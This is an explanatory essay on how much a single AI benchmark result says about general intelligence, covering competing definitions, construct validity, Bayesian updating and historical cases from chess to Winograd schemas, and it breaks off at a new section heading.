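# How much success on one AI benchmark says about general intelligence

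## Benchmarks, general intelligence and the step between them

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, which researchers use to compare AI systems. Companies publish benchmark scores when they release new models, and many readers take a high score as a sign that AI is getting closer to general intelligence. General intelligence is the ability to learn and perform well across a wide range of tasks, including unfamiliar ones. How strongly one score supports that conclusion depends partly on the test and partly on what the reader means by general intelligence, since researchers define it in several quite different ways.

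### How a benchmark produces a score

A test item might show a system the numbers 2, 4, 6, 8 and require the next one. The system gets a point for 10 and nothing for any other answer. A benchmark might contain several hundred such items, and the score is the percentage that the system gets right. Researchers call this kind of marking exact matching. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 445 benchmarks for language models and found that 81.3% of them used it.

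Even a test item as simple as continuing the sequence 2, 4, 6, 8 depends on a judgement by the person who wrote it. Doubling the position in the sequence gives 10 as the next number, but Legg and Hutter (2007) point out in *Universal Intelligence* that the polynomial 2k⁴ − 20k³ + 70k² − 98k + 48 fits the same four numbers and gives 58. Examiners accept only 10, because it comes from the simpler rule.

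A score also means little if the system has already seen the answers. *The emerging science of machine learning benchmarks*, from the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems, describes the standard safeguard as a simple trick: split the data in two, let developers do anything they like with the training set, and rank their models on the test set. But today's language models learn from much of the public internet, which may include a published test and its answers. Researchers call it contamination when training data contains test items or close copies of them. Careful benchmark makers therefore keep a held-out set of items, which they withhold from developers and from training data so that nobody can prepare for them directly.

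A benchmark score depends on both the model and its harness, the software that controls the model's memory, tools, prompts and number of attempts. For the number puzzle, the harness is little more than a line of instructions. For a task such as repairing a fault in a large program, it determines what the model sees and when it has to stop, which can greatly affect the score. Lewis (2026), in *Same Model, Different Harness*, changed only how a harness shortened old material and reacted when work stalled. When the model's context was tightly limited, these changes raised its complete solutions from 43 to 72 on a set of 169 coding tasks. But Liu and Han (2026), in *What Does a Harness Buy?*, ran seven models through three widely used harnesses and found that switching harnesses usually changed about as many outcomes as rerunning the same one, though one harness trailed by 8 to 9 points with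 one model and led by 14 with another.

### Four meanings of general intelligence

Legg and Hutter wanted a definition that would apply to any system at all. In words, theirs is an agent's "ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments". In symbols:

$$\Upsilon(\pi) = \sum_{\mu \in E} 2^{-K(\mu)}\, V_{\mu}^{\pi}$$

Here π is the agent, and μ is an environment, such as a game, a puzzle or a job, that sends the agent observations and rewards. V is the total reward the agent can expect in that environment. K(μ) is the length, in bits, of the shortest computer program that describes the environment, so the weight 2 to the power −K(μ) halves with every extra bit. E is the set of all environments that a computer could simulate and in which total reward cannot exceed 1. The agent's universal intelligence, Υ, is the sum of its weighted expected rewards over E. For example, an environment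 with a 10-bit description would have a weight of about one in a thousand, and one with a 20-bit description about one in a million.

In this formula, a single benchmark contributes only a few terms to an infinite sum. Legg and Hutter apply it to Deep Blue, IBM's chess computer. Its V for chess is very high, but chess is complex and so has a small weight, and Deep Blue scores almost nothing in other environments. It ranks below a crude program that keeps a table of which actions have brought reward so far. Success across a great many environments, especially simple ones, would be good evidence of general intelligence. Nobody can measure this exactly, because K is not computable, and Legg and Veness (2011), in *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure*, concede that it is hard to build a practical test from the formula. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence*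 (2025) accepts the link between intelligence and good decisions in many environments but rejects Occam's razor, the preference for simple hypotheses, as a reason for giving simple environments the most weight. With different weights, Deep Blue's success at chess could count for far more.

Chollet (2019) argues in *On the Measure of Intelligence* that developers can produce skill at any one task with enough training data or built-in knowledge. Chollet therefore defines intelligence as efficiency in acquiring new skills, taking into account what the system knew at the start, how much practice it had, and how far the test departs from that practice. Skill at chess is a fair sign of wider ability in a person, who had to learn the game with the same mind that learns everything else, but not in a chess program, which did not learn it that way. Chollet writes that "there is no task X such that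 skill at X demonstrates intelligence", unless X itself consists of learning new skills across a broad range of tasks.

A task is out of distribution for a system if it differs in kind from the system's training data. Transfer is success on tasks other than those the system was trained or tested on. If a system practises on thousands of number sequences with constant steps and then continues 5, 8, 11, 14 correctly, it has handled a new example of a familiar kind, which Chollet calls local generalisation. If it also solved puzzles about coloured shapes, with no practice on anything like them, that would be transfer to an out-of-distribution task. Chollet's definition gives most weight to tasks that neither the system nor its developers had seen before. Chollet created the ARC puzzles, which began the ARC-AGI series, to try to supply such tasks.

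*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) defines artificial general intelligence (AGI) mainly by its breadth, as an AI that matches the versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult. The paper adapts human tests for ten broad abilities from the Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, the leading psychological model of human cognition, and makes each ability worth 10 points out of 100. GPT-4, from 2023, scored 27 and GPT-5, from 2025, scored 57. GPT-5 had full marks in mathematics and zero in long-term memory storage, the capacity to keep learning from new experience. Mathematics can contribute at most 10 points to the total, and GPT-5's improvement in it accounts for 6 of the 30 points between the two models.

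Critics have objected both to averaging the scores and to the tests themselves. *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI* (2025) argues that a plain average lets strength in one area make up for a severe weakness in another, whereas general intelligence in people means consistent adequacy across all areas. If the ten scores were multiplied instead of added, GPT-5's zero in one area would make its total zero. In *Stop Evaluating AI with Human Tests, Develop Principled, AI-specific Tests instead*, Sühr, Dorner and colleagues (2026) compare giving human psychological tests to language models with putting a heart-rate monitor on a robot arm, which may well produce a reading but not a measurement of heart rate. Psychologists calibrate such tests on people. A test can support comparisons between people and machines only if it satisfies measurement invariance, meaning that two test-takers with the same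 level of the trait have the same chance of giving each answer, whichever group they come from.

The last definition comes from OpenAI's charter, which describes AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". *Our principles* (Altman, 2026) keeps AGI as the company's mission without restating that definition, but the definition remains common. The closest evidence that an AI meets it would come from tests built from real jobs. *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025), for example, draws on the work of experienced professionals in 44 occupations. Hendrycks and colleagues say they measure "human-level AI, not economy-level AI". Their ten abilities include holding a musical beat, which few employers pay for, but exclude the specialist know-how that many employers pay for.

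One result can therefore weigh heavily under one definition and hardly at all under another. The table takes two imaginary results.

| Definition | Full marks on a school mathematics benchmark | Learning one unfamiliar game as quickly as a person |
|---|---|---|
| Performance over all computable environments (Legg and Hutter) | Very little: a few environments out of infinitely many | Little, unless the same holds for many other games |
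| Efficiency in acquiring skills (Chollet) | Almost nothing until one knows how much practice the system had | A good deal, if the game was also new to the developers |
| Breadth of human abilities (Hendrycks and colleagues) | At most 10 points of 100, if the test runs from arithmetic to calculus | Part of the 10 points for on-the-spot reasoning |
| Economically valuable work (OpenAI) | As much as the share of paid work that turns on such mathematics | Little directly, though many jobs require learning on the spot |

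*On the Measure of a Model* (2025) suggests dropping the word "intelligent" and asking how generally and reliably a model performs. That would end some disputes over terminology, but it would not solve the harder problem of inferring a model's performance on untested tasks from its results on tested ones.

### Construct validity

Psychologists judge the step from a test score to an ability by its construct validity, the degree to which the test measures the ability that people say it measures. The idea goes back to Lee Cronbach and Paul Meehl in 1955, and it arose because nobody can observe a trait such as intelligence directly. *AI Evaluation* (Hernández-Orallo, 2014) distinguishes tasks, which are instruments, from abilities, which are constructs. *When high scores don’t mean high intelligence* (Bean, Hafner and colleagues) gives the everyday example of online puzzles that label players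 "smarter than 95% of CEOs" for solving a sudoku quickly.

Bean and colleagues judge GSM8K, a well-known collection of grade-school mathematics word problems, to be a generally valid test of grade-school mathematics. Its makers also offered it as a test of informal reasoning, but its scores are less closely tied to that ability, because the problems also require reading comprehension and the makers did not separate the two. Going from "solves these problems" to "is good at school mathematics", then to "reasons well", then to "is generally intelligent" requires fresh evidence at every step, yet only 53.4% of the articles in the review presented any evidence of construct validity. People usually care about the wider ability, however. Kearns (2025), in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, writes that users care whether a system can do mathematics because that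 determines whether it can file their taxes or teach their children.

Raji, Bender and colleagues (2021), in *AI and the Everything in the Whole Wide World Benchmark*, argue that no benchmark result can establish that a system has general abilities. Their title comes from a Sesame Street book in which Grover tours a museum of everything in the world, then opens a door labelled "Everything Else" and steps outside. They compare a dataset to the museum because it is finite, specific and made by particular people in a particular place, and adding more to it does not make it general.

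Raji and colleagues draw their evidence from two well-known benchmarks, GLUE and ImageNet. The makers of GLUE, a test of "general language understanding", collected 30 proposals from an informal survey of colleagues, then filtered them largely on practical grounds such as licences and file formats. In ImageNet, a large collection of labelled pictures, 45% of the images came from the United States and about 1% from China. Raji and colleagues grant that a benchmark like GLUE can test transfer among its own tasks, but deny that this amounts to understanding language in general. Companies have nonetheless drawn broader conclusions from such results. In January 2021 Microsoft called its model's above-human score on SuperGLUE, GLUE's successor, "an important milestone toward general AI". The paper deliberately sets AGI aside and deals with claims about general vision or language, but if a finite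 test cannot measure those abilities, it can hardly measure intelligence as a whole.

A finite set of tasks could represent a much larger one if it were sampled at random, just as a pollster can learn about a nation from a thousand randomly chosen people. But no one has a list of all possible tasks to sample from. Even within narrower fields, Bean and colleagues found that only 17.1% of benchmarks used random sampling for any of their items. They give the example of problems from a school competition that bans calculators. The numbers in these problems make the arithmetic easy, so success on them is a poor guide to performance with larger numbers. This sampling problem is the strongest part of the case against "general" benchmarks, and it means that a high score is not proof of general intelligence. The score is still some evidence, and Raji and colleagues say they do not deny that benchmarks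 are useful.

### A limited instrument can still be useful

A benchmark, like a thermometer, can be useful despite its limits. A thermometer directly registers only the length of a column of liquid, but people rely on it because that length follows temperature over a known range and they know what else can affect it, such as direct sunlight. Koyejo similarly argues in *Compass and certificate* that a benchmark score can guide progress without certifying that a system is ready for use, and that much of the quarrel over benchmarks comes from people who have different uses in mind.

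In *A benchmark is a sensor*, Ihle and Bynke treat a benchmark score as a reading, with a margin of error, on a scale of overall capability that the research group Epoch AI computes from many benchmarks. In their simple model, a score of 50% on a set of very hard mathematics problems locates a system on that scale to within about 0.75 points. A score of 95% locates it only to within about 4 points, because nearly every problem is too easy to distinguish a strong system from a stronger one, a condition researchers call saturation.

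A benchmark is a less well-founded measure than a thermometer. Thermodynamics explains what temperature is, but *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis* observes that no theory yet explains what intelligence is. A rise from 50% to 60% on a benchmark may not be the same advance as a rise from 80% to 90%, whereas one degree Celsius is the same step anywhere on the scale.

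Without such a theory, a reader has to rule out other explanations for a score, much as someone using a thermometer checks that it isn't in sunlight. Suppose a system answers 10 to the number puzzle. It may have worked out the rule, but the puzzle may also have been in its training data, or its developers may have trained it on thousands of similar puzzles to get a good score. Sühr and colleagues note that on some personality questionnaires, a model that gives the same answer to every question can score near the human average, because the scoring reverses some of the items and the errors cancel out. Low scores need checking too. Of the benchmarks that Bean and colleagues reviewed, 21.1% require answers in a specific format, and a model that gets the format wrong can fail questions it would otherwise get right.

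Interpreting any result, good or bad, requires considering what else could explain the score and how likely each explanation is. A high score should barely change anyone's belief if it would be almost as probable without general intelligence as with it. The likelihood ratio measures how many times more probable the score is with general intelligence than without it.

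## How to work out the size of an update

Each claim needs its own likelihood ratio, and a single benchmark result can be evidence for or against at least three claims: that the system is generally intelligent, that it is more generally capable than its predecessor, and that general intelligence will arrive sooner than people had expected. News reports often don't distinguish between these claims, but the same result can support one and count against another.

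A better model can make the early arrival of AGI less probable if the improvement is smaller than it might have been. OpenAI's GPT-5, from 2025, is an example. *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026?* (Wiblin, 2026) points out that GPT-5 was exactly on the existing upward trend in capabilities, so it was an improvement on earlier models. METR, a group that evaluates AI models, measures how long a software task (in working time for a human professional) a model can complete half the time. GPT-5 managed about 2 hours 17 minutes. But in Redwood Research's *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (2025), Ryan Greenblatt had taken seriously some arguments for very fast progress that year, perhaps as far as 8-hour tasks. When that did not happen, he judged AGI before 2029 "substantially less likely".

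A system can also lead its rivals without being general. In November 2026 Epoch AI tried six models on its own staff's work, and none met its standard for an employee (Epoch AI, *Our latest work*, 2026). The six included Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, which top its index of overall capability. One benchmark isn't enough even to show that a system is more capable than its predecessor. *On the Measure of a Model* compares scores on the ARC-AGI puzzles with scores on LMArena, which reflects human preferences between models, and finds that a model that scores higher on one does not necessarily score higher on the other.

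Predicting when an AI milestone will arrive also requires converting scores into dates. In AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), Daniel Kokotajlo moved his median date for an "automated coder", an AI that a leading company would choose to keep over all its human software engineers, from late 2029 to mid 2028. One reason was that the task lengths METR measures seemed to be doubling every 4 months, rather than every 5.5 as he had previously estimated. But he also cut the task length he thought the milestone required from three years to one, because Claude Opus 4.6 had impressed him. The group's *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) concedes that nobody knows what task length corresponds to an automated coder, or whether any finite one does.

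### Bayes' rule in odds form

Once the claim is clear, Bayes' rule gives the size of the update. It is easiest to use with odds, which divide the probability that a claim is true by the probability that it is false, so that 10% becomes odds of 1 to 9:

$$\frac{P(G \mid R)}{P(\text{not } G \mid R)} = \frac{P(G)}{P(\text{not } G)} \times \frac{P(R \mid G)}{P(R \mid \text{not } G)}$$

G is the claim and R is the result. The left side is the odds of G after the result. The right side contains the prior odds, which are the odds of G before the result, and the likelihood ratio.

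In an invented example, a reader gives a new system a 10% chance of being generally intelligent. A generally intelligent system would pass a certain test with probability 0.9, and any other system would pass with probability 0.3. The likelihood ratio for a pass is therefore 0.9 / 0.3 = 3. If the system passes, the reader's odds are multiplied by 3, from 1:9 to 3:9, and the probability rises to 25%.

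Now suppose the developers had trained the system on tasks like those in the test, so that it would pass with probability 0.8 even without general intelligence. The likelihood ratio would fall to 1.125, and a pass would raise the probability of general intelligence only from 10% to 11%. If instead the task were so unfamiliar that only 5% of systems without general intelligence would pass, the ratio would be 18, and the same prior and result would give odds of 2 to 1, or a probability of 67%.

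The same rule applies to a failure. In the original example, a generally intelligent system would fail with probability 0.1 and any other system with probability 0.7. The ratio is one seventh, so a failure lowers the reader's probability that the system is generally intelligent from 10% to 1.6%. A failure changes the odds more than a pass would, because a generally intelligent system would rarely fail.

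But a poor harness can make a capable system fail. If it would make a generally intelligent system fail 40% of the time, the ratio is 0.4 to 0.7 and the probability drops only to 6%. The harness would presumably hurt other systems too, and if their failure rate rose from 70% to 85%, the probability would drop to 5%. A poor harness may have caused a failure of this kind on the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO), the leading contest for school students. According to Epoch AI's *We didn’t learn much from the IMO* (2025), Google's publicly available Gemini 2.5 Pro fell short of a gold medal when the testing project MathArena tried it on the problems. A UCLA professor then claimed to have got gold-level answers from the same model by changing only the harness, though Epoch AI notes that nobody had independently verified this.

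### What success reveals about method

Roitblat (2025), in *Some things to know about achieving artificial general intelligence*, objects to inferring general intelligence from test results at all. The inference is that a generally intelligent system would pass this test, this system passed, and therefore it is generally intelligent. This is the fallacy of affirming the consequent, because something other than general intelligence may have produced the pass. Roitblat compares it to inferring who took some cookies from the fact that they are missing.

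One of Roitblat's examples is Winogrande, a test of common sense built on ambiguous pronouns. In "The city councilmen refused the demonstrators a permit because they feared violence", a person knows that "they" are the councilmen. A program might get this right just because "feared" appears more often near "councilmen" in its training text. Ten models score above 85% on Winogrande, but you can't tell from the scores whether any of them works this way.

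Roitblat is right that a pass doesn't prove general intelligence, but wrong to conclude that benchmarks are "of no value" for inferring the cause of a correct answer. An empty cookie jar isn't proof that the child who was home alone took the cookies, though it gives a parent more reason to think so than a full one would. Suppose that a generally intelligent system is certain to pass. The likelihood ratio is then 1 divided by the probability that a system without general intelligence passes. This ratio is greater than 1 unless every such system would pass too, so a pass is otherwise evidence of general intelligence, and the evidence is stronger when other ways of passing are less common.

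The size of the update also depends on how likely a rival explanation is. Roitblat suggests that developers could beat the ARC-AGI puzzles by generating every pattern the rules allow and paying people to label each one, so that the model would only look up the labellers' answers. If developers had done this, a pass would be no evidence about the model's reasoning. A reader who thinks they probably didn't should discount the pass only slightly.

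Researchers can sometimes measure how often an AI succeeds without using the skill that a benchmark is meant to test. Zhang and Li (2026), in *Are We Measuring Scientific Intelligence?*, gave AI agents biology questions with data files, and also made versions of the files with the evidence for the answer removed or reversed. On questions about single-cell data, Claude agents were right 95% of the time with the data and 83% of the time without any. Even if analysing the data guaranteed a correct answer, then, a correct answer would multiply the odds that an agent had analysed the data by at most 1/0.83, or about 1.2. Under Zhang and Li's stricter measure, a correct answer counts only if the agent also reacts when the evidence is removed and follows it when it is reversed. The agents scored 41% on that measure. On ten tasks about genes, hiding the gene names raised the share of runs that followed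 reversed evidence from 58% to 93%, which suggests that the agents' existing knowledge had sometimes kept them from following the data.

Developers' accounts of their methods are also evidence. Willison's *OpenAI's gold medal performance on the International Math Olympiad* quotes a post by OpenAI researcher Alexander Wei, who wrote that the company's model reached gold-medal level at the 2025 olympiad "not via narrow, task-specific methodology". His statement makes a narrow route to the medal less likely and so raises the likelihood ratio. It should raise the ratio less than an outside inspection of the training with the same finding would, because a company has an interest in describing its model as general.

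### Goodman's riddle

Reynolds (2026), in *When Benchmark Inferences Do Not Compose*, applies a 1955 puzzle about induction by the philosopher Nelson Goodman to AI tests. Every emerald examined so far is green. Goodman's term "grue" covers things examined before some future date and found to be green, along with things first examined after that date and found to be blue. Every emerald examined so far is therefore also grue. The hypotheses "all emeralds are green" and "all emeralds are grue" fit every observation equally well, but they predict different colors for the next emerald dug up after that date.

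Benchmark scores have the same problem, even when described in ordinary words. Reynolds gives the example of a model that does well on legal questions. It may be good at legal reasoning in general, at questions that supply all the relevant text, or at recognising patterns in questions from familiar sources. All three descriptions fit the scores, but they imply different results when a lawyer asks for a memo that requires finding the current law. A thousand more questions written the same way might not help to tell them apart.

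The invented example from earlier shows how this changes the arithmetic. Systems without general intelligence passed 30% of the time, but that could be an average over two groups. A reader might give a 10% chance that the system is generally intelligent, a 30% chance that it is a specialist, and a 60% chance that it is simply weak. The first two would each pass with probability 0.9, and the weak system would certainly fail. A pass rules out the weak system and leaves 25% for general intelligence and 75% for the specialist, the same 1 to 3 ratio as before the test. Passing a second test of the same kind would leave these probabilities unchanged. A reader who treated that test as independent and multiplied the odds by 3 again would wrongly arrive at 50%. If a specialist would pass the second test only 10% of the time and a generally intelligent system 90% of the time, a pass would raise the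 probability of general intelligence to 75%.

Goodman's solution was to prefer terms with a history of successful predictions, such as "green", over terms without one, such as "grue". A Bayesian would put that preference into the prior. "Good at mathematics" has a long record of predicting what else a person can do, but a much shorter record for machines, so a reader should be slower to assume that it predicts the same abilities in a machine.

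The same riddle arises in forecasts of progress. According to Wiblin, Anthropic's Mythos model made six months' worth of progress in three on the company's own capability index. Progress might have become permanently faster, or Anthropic might have gained a single boost from training a much larger model. Both explanations fitted the jump but implied different rates of progress afterwards. Over the next two months, improvement returned to its old rate, which favours the single boost, though Wiblin warns that two data points so close together can't settle the question.

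### Why expected results change little

Someone who already expects a result has largely allowed for it in their prior. Bayes' rule turns this into a limit:

$$P(G \mid R) \leq \frac{P(G)}{P(R)}$$

P(R) is the probability the reader gave to the result before seeing it, allowing for both the chance that the claim is true and the chance that it is false. A result that seemed 80% likely can multiply the probability of any claim by at most 1.25. In the invented case of targeted training, the reader should have given a pass a probability of 0.81. The pass raises the probability of the claim by about one percentage point, while a failure would have lowered it by nearly five.

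A survey of 421 people at the start of 2025 gives a real example. The median forecast for FrontierMath, a very hard mathematics benchmark, was 40%, and the best score at the end of the year was 40.7%. Progress on a benchmark of machine-learning research tasks was almost as close to the forecast. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* also compares people who expected machines to outdo human workers at every task by 2030 with people who expected this later. The two groups' forecasts were about equally accurate, so the results gave little reason to prefer one group's timeline to the other's. Some people with long timelines also expect high scores but think that benchmarks are a poor guide. The big surprise was the combined annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI, which reached $30.4 billion against a median forecast of $16 billion.

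Unexpected results deserve larger updates, and it helps to decide how large in advance. In *IMO challenge bet with Eliezer*, Christiano (2022) gave an 8% chance that an AI would win olympiad gold by 2025, while Eliezer Yudkowsky gave 16%. A gold would therefore favour Yudkowsky's forecast by 2 to 1, or one bit of evidence. No gold would favour Christiano's by 92 to 84, or about an eighth of a bit. Christiano also wrote that a gold might raise his probability of transformative AI by 2040 from 25% to 40%, which implies a likelihood ratio of 2. To be consistent with his 8% forecast, he would have had to lower the 25% to just under 24% after four years without a gold. Google and OpenAI systems won gold in July 2025.

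By the summer of 2025, an IMO gold was no longer such a surprise. Epoch AI's *What will the IMO tell us about AI math capabilities?*, written before the contest, gave Google's specialised proof system AlphaProof a 70% chance of gold, almost all of it through brute-force solutions that would show nothing new. Anyone who had followed the field since 2022 should already have gradually made a large part of Christiano's 15-point update.

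General-purpose language models won the medals by solving five of the six problems, but Epoch AI concluded that the contest had revealed little. On the difficulty scale of Evan Chen, a coach of the US team, the five rated between 5 and 25, and in May a Google model had already solved a problem rated 30. The sixth rated 50, so failing to solve it ruled out only extremely rapid progress. Epoch AI's own forecast makes this conclusion slightly awkward. It had given only a 5% chance that a language model would either produce a creative solution or solve one of the traditionally hardest problems, numbers 3 and 6. The models solved number 3, so, taken literally, the 5% event happened. But number 3 was unusually easy that year (it can be solved by trying out some prime numbers), and a reader should use the most detailed description of a result available. However, details discovered afterwards can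 be used to explain away any surprise. Epoch AI had at least warned beforehand that medals were a fickle measure and that the method of solution would matter more.

A small update is also different from a low estimate. The olympiad gave little evidence either way about whether language models could be creative in mathematics. In May 2026, as Wiblin recounts, an OpenAI language model without specialised mathematical training disproved a well-known conjecture about unit distances, which is far stronger evidence of such creativity.

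### Generality as a matter of degree

All the calculations so far treat general intelligence as something a system either has or lacks. This keeps them short but loses most of the information a benchmark might provide. For example, GPT-5 scored more than twice as high as GPT-4 on the scale devised by Hendrycks and colleagues, but both would count as "not general".

A reader can instead spread the probability over several levels of generality. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a new system might handle 20%, 50% or 80% of unfamiliar kinds of task, and that the reader gives these levels probabilities of 50%, 40% and 10%. Suppose also that systems at these levels would pass a particular test with probabilities of 30%, 60% and 90%. After a pass, the reader's probabilities for the three levels become 31%, 50% and 19%, and the average estimate of the share of tasks the system can handle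 rises from 38% to 46%. A yes-or-no estimate that counted only the 80% level as general would rise from 10% to 19%, but it would leave out the middle level's rise from 40% to 50%.

Roitblat doubts that progress towards general intelligence can be measured on a scale. Counting solved problems doesn't measure it, because a pocket calculator can solve a nearly infinite number of them, and the decisive inventions may come suddenly, with no partial success beforehand. The calculator example is a good reason to count kinds of task instead, though people will disagree about where one kind ends and another begins. A reader who expects sudden progress can put most of the probability on the lowest and highest levels. Reynolds worries that a single number for how well a result supports "generality" doesn't show which extension beyond the tested questions it supports. A score may be strong evidence about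 new questions from the same template but very weak evidence about open-ended professional work.

### When the probabilities are guesses

One objection is that nobody knows these probabilities, so Bayes' rule merely makes guesses look precise. Christiano's bet drew a similar complaint from a commenter, who thought that if Yudkowsky won, observers should shift their trust in the two forecasters by a factor of about 1.05, far less than 2. Christiano largely agreed, partly because the bet compared a few hours' thought on each side and was an imperfect test of their deeper views.

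We can answer the objection by varying the guesses and seeing which conclusions change. The table does this for the invented test results, with priors from 2% to 30%.

| Result | Likelihood ratio | From 2% | From 10% | From 30% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pass after targeted training | 1.125 | 2.2% | 11% | 33% |
| Pass on the original test | 3 | 5.8% | 25% | 56% |
| Pass on an unfamiliar task | 18 | 27% | 67% | 89% |
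| Failure on the original test | 0.14 | 0.3% | 1.6% | 5.8% |
| Failure with a poor harness | 0.57 | 1.2% | 6% | 20% |

The final probabilities depend on the reader's prior. After a pass on the unfamiliar task, one reader thinks general intelligence unlikely and another is nearly convinced, though they agree completely about the strength of the evidence. Whatever the prior, a pass after targeted training should barely change anyone's estimate, and a failure is much weaker evidence when the harness is poor than when it isn't.

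The guesses also differ in how much they affect the update. If the probability that a generally intelligent system would pass is between 0.7 and 1, the likelihood ratio for a pass varies by a factor of only 1.4. If the probability for other systems is between 0.05 and 0.8, the ratio varies by a factor of 16. After a pass, it is therefore most useful to find out how easily a system could succeed without general intelligence, while after a failure it is usually more useful to find out how easily a generally intelligent system could have failed.

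Results from existing specialised systems, along with past olympiad papers, can turn the first of these guesses into an estimate. AlphaProof, which only does mathematics, worked with a companion system for geometry to solve four of the six olympiad problems in 2024. Four full solutions had been enough for gold in three of the previous ten years. In the discussion of Christiano's bet in 2022, a former jury member for a harder contest worked through the 2015 olympiad and judged that a program with dedicated solvers for geometry and certain kinds of equation might have scored 35 of the 42 points, without coming close to solving the hardest problem. Anyone who had seen that estimate should have put the chance of a narrow system winning gold in a favourable year above 5%.

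## What earlier benchmark successes turned out to mean

Since the 1950s, researchers have chosen tests that they expected only a broadly intelligent machine to pass. Machines have now passed many of them. Looking at what else those machines could do gives a rough idea of how often systems pass such tests without general intelligence.

### Chess and Go

In 1958 Allen Newell, Cliff Shaw and Herbert Simon, who had written an early chess program, wrote in *Chess-Playing Programs and the Problem of Complexity* that anyone who built a successful chess machine would seem to have "penetrated to the core of human intellectual endeavor". They considered that someone might find a trick as different from human thought as a wheel is from a leg, but they saw no sign of one. A year earlier, Simon had predicted that a computer would be world chess champion within ten years, according to Chess Programming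 Wiki's *Herbert Simon*.

IBM's Deep Blue beat the world chess champion, Garry Kasparov, in 1997, forty years after Allen Newell and Herbert Simon predicted that a computer would be champion within ten. Its methods were very different from a human player's. It examined up to 200 million positions a second on chips made for chess, and judged them by rules that its engineers had tuned with the help of grandmasters. Its search relied on alpha-beta, a method Newell and Simon had helped to invent, which skips lines of play that cannot change the choice of move. These methods did not enable Deep Blue to play any other game, even draughts.

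People then looked to Go as a test of machine intelligence because it has far more possible moves than chess. Within months of Kasparov's defeat, George Johnson wrote in the *New York Times* that a computer victory over a Go champion would be a sign that artificial intelligence was becoming as good as the real thing. In 2016, DeepMind's AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, one of the world's strongest players, by four games to one. AlphaGo searched through possible moves using neural networks trained on about 30 million positions from human games and then on games against itself, and it could play only Go.

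AlphaZero, the successor to AlphaGo, learned chess, Go and the Japanese game shogi from only their rules, and beat the best programs at all three. Its breadth was real but limited. Each game required training a separate network, and the method depended on exact rules and a clear winner, which most problems outside games don't have.

The technique behind AlphaGo proved useful for a wider range of tasks than any of the trained systems. In *The Defeat of the Winograd Schema Challenge* (2022), Kocijan, Davis and colleagues credit AlphaGo's combination of self-play and reinforcement learning (learning from rewards) with making later progress at the negotiation game Diplomacy possible. DeepMind also used AlphaZero's training method in AlphaProof, its mathematics olympiad system. A reader in 2016 could therefore have correctly judged AlphaGo hardly more general than Deep Blue while also correctly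 expecting faster progress at other games and at proofs.

### Recognising pictures and understanding sentences

In ImageNet's yearly contest, programs sorted photographs into 1,000 categories, and an answer counted as an error if none of a program's five guesses was right. In 2012 a neural network called AlexNet had an error rate of 15.3%, against 26.2% for the runner-up. By February 2015 a Microsoft team had reached 4.94%, just below the 5.1% estimated for a practised human. The team warned that this did not make machine vision better than human vision in general, since machines still misidentified everyday objects that no person would get wrong. Networks also did worse on new photographs that researchers had gathered in the same way as the originals.

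ImageNet success did carry over to other visual tasks if developers retrained the network. Kornblith, Shlens and Le (2019), in *Do Better ImageNet Models Transfer Better?*, retrained 16 networks on 12 other image datasets and found a correlation of 0.96 between accuracy on ImageNet and on the new datasets. So a high ImageNet score was good evidence that a network was a useful starting point for image recognition, but it had little bearing on anything else.

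GLUE combines nine language tasks, some with very little training data, and was designed to reward models that could carry knowledge from one task to another. Systems overtook the human score on GLUE in little more than a year, and on SuperGLUE, its harder replacement, about 20 months after that benchmark's release. The winning systems had first learned to fill in missing words in a huge body of text, and developers then usually trained a separate copy on each task.

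That last step could teach a model shortcuts. In *Right for the Wrong Reasons*, McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen (2019) tested Google's BERT, a leading model of this type, after it had been trained on a GLUE task of judging whether one sentence follows from another. BERT tended to answer yes whenever the sentences shared their words, so it inferred "The doctor paid the actor" from "The doctor was paid by the actor". It did far worse than guessing on items designed to catch this habit. Yet the first stage of training had produced a widely useful model, and Google was using BERT in its search engine by the end of 2019.

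### Winograd schemas

In 2010, the computer scientist Hector Levesque proposed a test built from pairs of sentences called Winograd schemas. He intended it as a better measure of understanding than the Turing test, in which a machine tries to pass for a person in conversation. In the sentence "The city councilmen refused the demonstrators a permit because they feared violence", "they" means the councilmen. If "feared" becomes "advocated", "they" means the demonstrators. The testers would choose one sentence of each pair at random, so any clue that didn't depend on the changed word would be right only half the time on average. Kocijan and colleagues, some of whom helped develop the test, recall believing that a solution would open the way to machines capable of tasks unique to human intelligence.

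Douglas Hofstadter, who wrote *Gödel, Escher, Bach*, disagreed from the start. In February 2011 he wrote to one of the developers that the challenge would attract clever engineers who would find brute-force ways to solve this one kind of puzzle without touching the problem of understanding. For years no method worked. Six systems entered the only competition, in 2016, and the best scored 58%, when guessing would score about 50%. Most of the other systems contained only the facts needed for the published examples, and they did no better than chance on new examples.

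Then accuracy on the standard set of 273 sentences rose from 72.5% in May 2019 to 90.1% in November. The winning system was a language model that its developers had trained further on tens of thousands of similar sentences. Kocijan and colleagues conclude that the test was easy for people and easy to mark, but was not an adequate test of common sense. They cite work by Yanai Elazar and others, who found that the performance of existing models dropped significantly when they tightened the scoring and changed the training to remove giveaways. A model trained this way might use the fact that small things fit into large ones to resolve a pronoun, but be unable to use it for anything else. The sentences also covered less than their inventors had intended. For example, only one depended on what people know about each other's beliefs.

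The Winograd Schema Challenge tests whether a machine can work out what a pronoun refers to. People do this by using common sense, and the test's developers assumed that a machine would have to do the same. "The Defeat of the Winograd Schema Challenge" identifies that assumption as the original mistake, and the diagnosis applies well beyond this test. Newell, Shaw and Simon, writing about chess, had at least allowed that a machine might succeed by a method quite different from a person's, as a wheel differs from a leg.

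Kocijan and colleagues seem right about the system that won in 2019 but too pessimistic about its method. They write that learning to handle such pronouns from vast amounts of text "is not even guaranteed to be progress" towards reliable common sense. Elazar's experiments covered only models with extra training on the task, as Kocijan and colleagues acknowledge. Models without that training were already producing different results.

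### Language models that learned by predicting text

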